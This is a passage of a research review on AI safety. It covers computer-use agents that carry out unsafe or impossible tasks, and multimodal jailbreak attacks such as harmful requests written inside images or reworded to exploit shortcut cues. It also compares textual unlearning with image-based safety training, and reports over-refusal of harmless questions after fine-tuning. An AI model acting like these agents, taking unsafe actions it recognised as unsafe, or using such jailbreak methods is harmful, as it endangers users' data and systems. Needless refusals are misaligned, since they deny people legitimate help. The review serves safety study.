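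### Agents that carry on regardless

Stopping partway through a task is different from refusing to answer. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested computer-use agents for what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to pursue a user's goal whether or not it is safe, sensible or possible.

The 90 tasks fall into three groups of 30. Some look harmless until the agent opens a file or reads a message, some leave out information the agent needs, and some are contradictory or impossible. The tasks with hidden harmful context extend the group's work on images, because the instruction is harmless and the danger is elsewhere. Agents completed the undesired action in 52.5% of these tasks. The researchers write that an agent would refuse the same content if it appeared in the instruction. This would be expected if safety training covers too little, but their main results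 don't include a rate for that comparison.

The problem also occurred without images. DeepSeek-R1, which takes only text, worked from a written description of the screen and had the highest rate of blind goal-directedness, 95.5%. Two small models had rates above 84% but completed only about a fifth of the undesired actions, mostly because they were not capable enough.

Simple instructions to pause before each step and reflect on the context helped some models a great deal. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. Other models improved less, and the researchers concluded that agents also need better training and monitors that follow the whole course of a task, though they tested neither.

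The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably brought out the problem, so the average rate of 80.8% across the nine models does not estimate how often agents misbehave in everyday use. An AI judge scored the runs using notes on what to look for in each task. It agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time, but this was measured on only 48 runs, all from GPT-4.1. Developers have since replaced the leading models in the test, so the rates describe the agents of 2025.

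### Narrow coverage or conflicting aims

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks in 2023. The first, mismatched generalization, is that safety training covers too little, missing some of the inputs a model is able to handle. The second is a conflict of objectives, since developers train a model both to help and to refuse, and some requests lead it to help when it should refuse. The tutorial slides *Causes of Vulnerabilities in LLM* include both, along with the danger that abilities grow faster than safeguards as models get larger.

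The results on encoder layers favour the explanation that safety training covers too little. The written request stayed the same and the picture was harmless, so the input contained no new reason to help. The internal measurements in the study of prompt formats also support this explanation, although they cannot fully distinguish a failure to recognize harm from a failure to act on it.

A conflict of objectives better explains some of what Fu and colleagues found. After a model had processed one document, even a harmless one, it was more likely to process others that it would normally refuse. They suggest that the model had started to prioritize usefulness and kept doing so.

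The agents provide the clearest cases of conflict. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked for it. o4-mini recommended a safer setting for some private files but applied the unsafe one anyway. The researchers did not count how often this happened. But these agents recognized the problem, and the gains from a simple reminder suggest that others could have recognized it without further training.

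Supporters of the coverage argument could reply that safety training teaches models to refuse in conversation but includes few examples of stopping in the middle of a task. That is plausible, but almost any failure can be explained afterward as a gap in coverage. A stricter test would be to measure how far an input is from the safety examples and use that to predict the refusal rate before running the model. The comparison of long and short documents comes closest to this.

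The success of the remedies doesn't show whether the main cause is narrow coverage or a conflict of objectives either, because extra refusal training could work by covering new inputs or by giving refusal more weight against helpfulness. If the main cause is narrow coverage, developers will need new safety examples for each kind of input they add, whereas if it is a conflict of objectives, a better balance between helping and refusing could protect a model even on inputs that its safety training never included.

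## Whether safety training on text alone can protect models that take images

If models comply with dangerous pictures because their safety training used only text, the obvious remedy is to train them on pictures too. In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani, Dong, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues at UCR tried a method that needs fewer resources: changing the language model with text alone. They reasoned that because every input ends up in the language model, this might protect it against attacks through any modality.

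Collecting safety examples that combine images and text takes a lot of human work, and developers would need a new collection for each modality they add. Harmful requests and answers in text are already plentiful.

Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training examples, such as someone's private data, from a model without retraining it from scratch. Textual unlearning instead targets a kind of behaviour. It trains the model on text alone to make harmful answers less likely while preserving its ordinary abilities.

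### The three training terms

The training minimizes a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(x_h, y_h) \;+\; \ell(x_h, y_r) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(F_0(x_n)\,\|\,F_t(x_n)\big)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request, $y_h$ a harmful answer to it, $y_r$ a refusal and $x_n$ an ordinary prompt. The loss $\ell$ is the negative log of the probability the model gives an answer, so it is large when that probability is low. The first term has a minus sign, so it pushes the model away from harmful answers, while the second pulls it towards refusals. The third is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions of the model in training, $F_t$, have moved from those of the original model, $F_0$. It keeps the two close on ordinary prompts.

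The image encoder and the projection layer stay frozen. Only the language model changes, through small sets of added weights called adapters.

Supervised fine-tuning has no loss term that pushes the model away from harmful answers. The researchers suspect that it makes the model memorize which requests to refuse, so the model starts to comply with an unfamiliar request and then continues. In some of their examples, a model trained with unlearning starts to comply but refuses partway through. They did not test this explanation separately.

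However, safety learned from text may not carry over to images even when every input passes through the language model. According to *Unraveling Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), adding an image shifts a model's internal representations away from those of text-only inputs, and safety learned on text does not transfer well to the shifted representations.

### Results on the LLaVA models

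For textual unlearning, Chakraborty and colleagues took harmful requests and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large text collection, and ordinary prompts from Truthful-QA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. They also trained versions of the models on images and text together. The table gives attack success rates on the Jailbreak in Pieces set, in which a disguised picture supplies the dangerous subject. Llama Guard, a language model, classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

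| Training | Harmful examples | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Training time on LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.7% | 54.9% | |
| Textual unlearning | PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.5% | 2.1% | 2.2 hours |
| Image-and-text unlearning | FigStep | 28.5% | 26.8% | 14.7 hours |
| Image-and-text fine-tuning | FigStep | 61.1% | 53.3% | 13.7 hours |
| Image-and-text fine-tuning | JailBreakV | 7.9% | 4.9% | 14.3 hours |

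Textual unlearning also worked on a larger LLaVA model, where attack success fell from 66.0% to 2.8%. It reduced attack success from 31.0% to 4.7% on InstructBLIP, which connects its image encoder to the language model differently.

Three volunteers rated answers from LLaVA-1.5 without knowing which version of the model had produced them. By their ratings, textual unlearning cut attack success on the Jailbreak in Pieces set from 92% to 7.7%. But they rated only 252 answers, about 17 for each combination of model version and test set.

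The same volunteers found that the original LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 46% of the harmful requests in plain text. Its safeguards were weak, so textual unlearning partly supplied basic safety training that leading commercial models already have. We can't tell from the large drop how much the method would add to a model that already refuses most written requests.

The effect on ordinary abilities was mixed. VQA tests short answers about pictures, and LLaVA-Instruct requires longer ones. The reward comes from another model that predicts how much people would like an answer.

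| Test | LLaVA-1.5 before | After | LLaVA-1.6 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy | 68.2% | 68.5% | 75.7% | 75.5% |
| Truthful-QA reward | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| LLaVA-Instruct reward | −0.31 | −0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Reward has no natural unit, but the fall of 0.18 on Truthful-QA is about a quarter of the gap between the two original models. The fall is a little surprising because the third training term used questions from the same collection to preserve the model's answers. Image-and-text unlearning did slightly worse on this test, at 0.25, so the fall was not unique to training on text.

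### Whether the image data was too narrow

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude in their abstract that unlearning with images and text offers "no potential benefits" over text alone. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the two versions of unlearning also used different datasets. FigStep is a small set with one kind of attack, a harmful request written inside a picture, while PKU-SafeRLHF covers a much wider range of harm.

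The FigStep training had another weakness, because the set contains requests but no answers. The researchers used the original LLaVA-1.5's answers as the harmful examples, but the volunteers judged only 54% of the answers they saw from that model on FigStep to be harmful. Unless the researchers filtered the training answers, the first term also pushed the model away from many harmless ones.

Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on JailBreakV, which draws on eight sources of attacks, nearly matched textual unlearning, at 7.9% against 7.5%. The volunteers found a wider gap on their small sample, 19.2% against 7.7%. The researchers never ran unlearning on JailBreakV, which would have been the natural comparison.

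They reply that image-and-text unlearning did worse because the available image sets had poor coverage, and that the breadth of harm in the training data matters more than its modality. The fine-tuning results support the point about breadth, since the same method left attack success at 61.1% with the narrow image set and 7.9% with the broad one. But if breadth explains the difference, the experiment provides little evidence about what images would add to an equally broad set.

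The May 2024 preprint, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment: Is Textual Unlearning All You Need?* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), made a stronger claim. The researchers wrote that even if image data made a model slightly more robust, the benefit would be negligible compared with the cost. They dropped that sentence from the version published that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They also added two models, a list of limitations and a seventh dataset, LLaVA-Instruct, which revealed the second fall in reward on LLaVA-1.5. The main attack results did not change.

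### Requests that only the picture makes dangerous

Hu, Liu and colleagues in Shanghai suspected that text-only training looked good because the tests were too easy. In *VLSBench* (2025), they examined four collections of harmful requests with images, including JailBreakV and the FigStep requests. When a version of Llama Guard that takes images judged a request harmful, it almost always reached the same verdict from the text alone. The difference was less than one percentage point on every collection, and at most five points with GPT-4o as the judge. A model can therefore pass such a test while ignoring the picture.

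Hu and colleagues therefore built a test of 2,241 pairs of pictures and text in which the text is harmless by itself. For example, a picture of drugs and syringes might be paired with a question about how much to use. They compared several kinds of training on LLaVA-1.5, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of safe answers, so higher is better. On VLSBench, an answer that adds a suitable warning counts as safe.

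| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | JailBreakV | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 6.6% |
| Text: a newer form of unlearning | 95.8% | 11.7% |
| Text: supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 14.0% |
| Text: DPO | 90.1% | 14.0% |
| Images and text: supervised fine-tuning | 81.9% | 21.3% |
| Images and text: DPO | 97.1% | 27.0% |
| Images and text: PPO | 88.0% | 35.5% |

On JailBreakV, supervised fine-tuning on text did as well as unlearning. This result counts against the idea that unlearning carries over to images because of its extra term. It also complicates the argument that ordinary safety training on text fails on images, since a few thousand text examples were enough when the danger was clear from the text.

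The two DPO rows come closest to separating the effect of modality from that of breadth. Hu and colleagues used the same 30,000 examples for both and removed the images for the text version. The model trained with images gave safe answers to 27.0% of VLSBench, compared with 14.0% for the model trained on text alone. The comparison is still a little unfair to text, because a question about a picture may make no sense without the picture. A better test would replace each picture with a written description.

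The advantage of image data was also much smaller on Qwen2-VL, a stronger model. It gave safe answers to 13.8% of VLSBench before training, 67.4% after fine-tuning on text and 78.4% after fine-tuning on images and text. Text alone produced most of the improvement, so the result fits the original proposal better than Hu and colleagues' emphasis on image data suggests.

Their criticism applies less clearly to the Jailbreak in Pieces set, which was not among the four collections. Its questions do not name the dangerous subject, although the wording of one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples makes the user's bad intentions plain. The fall from 75.7% to 7.5% is therefore some of the better evidence that text-only training can work when the danger is in the picture. However, there was no control that paired the same general questions with harmless pictures, so a model that refused every vague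 question about an object in a picture would get an excellent score.

### Refusals and other costs

Chakraborty and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless requests. Their VQA results show that the unlearned models still answered simple questions about pictures, but few of those questions resemble an attack.

When Hu and colleagues repeated textual unlearning with the same three terms and weights, it did far more damage. Their version of LLaVA-1.5 gave safe answers to 95% or more of the older tests, but scored zero on two tests of general ability and lost much of its score on two others. It often repeated itself instead of answering.

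The first term may have caused the collapse. A negative log probability has no upper limit, so training can keep reducing the total by making harmful answers ever less likely, even if everything else gets worse. Hu and colleagues also retrained the whole language model, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues trained only adapters, which probably limited the damage. The newer form of unlearning in the table uses a penalty that levels off once the harmful answer is unlikely enough. It kept most of the model's general ability, so the problem is with the earlier recipe, not text-only unlearning in general.

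Supervised fine-tuning has its own problem with harmless requests. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 after fine-tuning on VLGuard, a popular safety dataset of images and text. One common question word begins more than 80% of the dataset's safe questions, and another opening word appears only in unsafe ones. The fine-tuned model had partly learned to judge whether a question was safe by how it began.

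Rewording harmful questions to start with the "safe" word raised attack success from 0.2% to 55.0%, where an attack counted as successful if any of three rewordings worked. Starting harmless questions with the "unsafe" word raised refusals from 4.5% to 91.8%. Chen and colleagues then tried two forms of unlearning on the same data. With the better one, the same changes raised attack success only from 1.3% to 10.2% and refusals of harmless questions from 1.3% to 7.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell by one or two points.

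These results favour unlearning over fine-tuning, but they don't support using text alone, because Chen and colleagues unlearned from images and text together. If anything, the results weaken the claim that image data doesn't help with unlearning.

The unlearned model gave irrelevant answers to 94.0% of the harmful VLGuard requests and refused only 4.8%. The answers are irrelevant because the method scrambles the model's internal representation of a harmful request. This prevents harmful answers, but a refusal would tell a confused or distressed user why the model was not helping.

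### Whether the harmful answers come back

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the same three-term training to three models that combine images and text in different ways. On LLaVA-1.5, unlearning carried over better from text to images than from images to text. After textual unlearning, attacks with harmful images succeeded 0.4% of the time, while text attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time after unlearning from images. This supports intervening on text, although unlearning may hide an ability without removing it.

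But when the researchers presented the harmful requests as writing inside an image, up to 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviour returned, depending on the model. By contrast, Chakraborty and colleagues' volunteers had seen attack success fall from 54% to 6% on FigStep, which uses the same kind of image. The two studies measured different things, and the volunteers' sample was small, but the disagreement is too large to ignore. Balaji and colleagues propose concentrating the training on the parts of the network that most affect transfer between modalities. In their tests, this reduced the success of attacks using images of text from 19.2% to zero. The method needs a small set of examples in the other modality to find those parts, but not to train them.

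Specific facts seem harder to unlearn across modalities than harmful behaviour. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision to forget facts about 250 people, places and other subjects, such as where Taylor Swift was born. They then asked about each fact twice, once with the subject's name and once with a picture. Text-only unlearning transferred poorly to the questions with pictures, while unlearning with images and text also worked on the written questions.

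The difference may arise because a model can learn a general habit of refusing harmful requests, but no general habit covers a list of unrelated facts. If so, text-only unlearning is more likely to work for teaching a model to refuse than for removing particular dangerous knowledge.

None of the results on the Jailbreak in Pieces set involve an attacker who adapts to the defence. Chakraborty and colleagues used existing images and left altered images designed to defeat an unlearned model to future research. Chen and colleagues added computer-optimized text to their requests, and attack success stayed below 4% after unlearning, but they had optimized that text against the original LLaVA-1.5. An attacker with a copy of the unlearned model could optimize against it or retrain it on harmful answers, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested neither.
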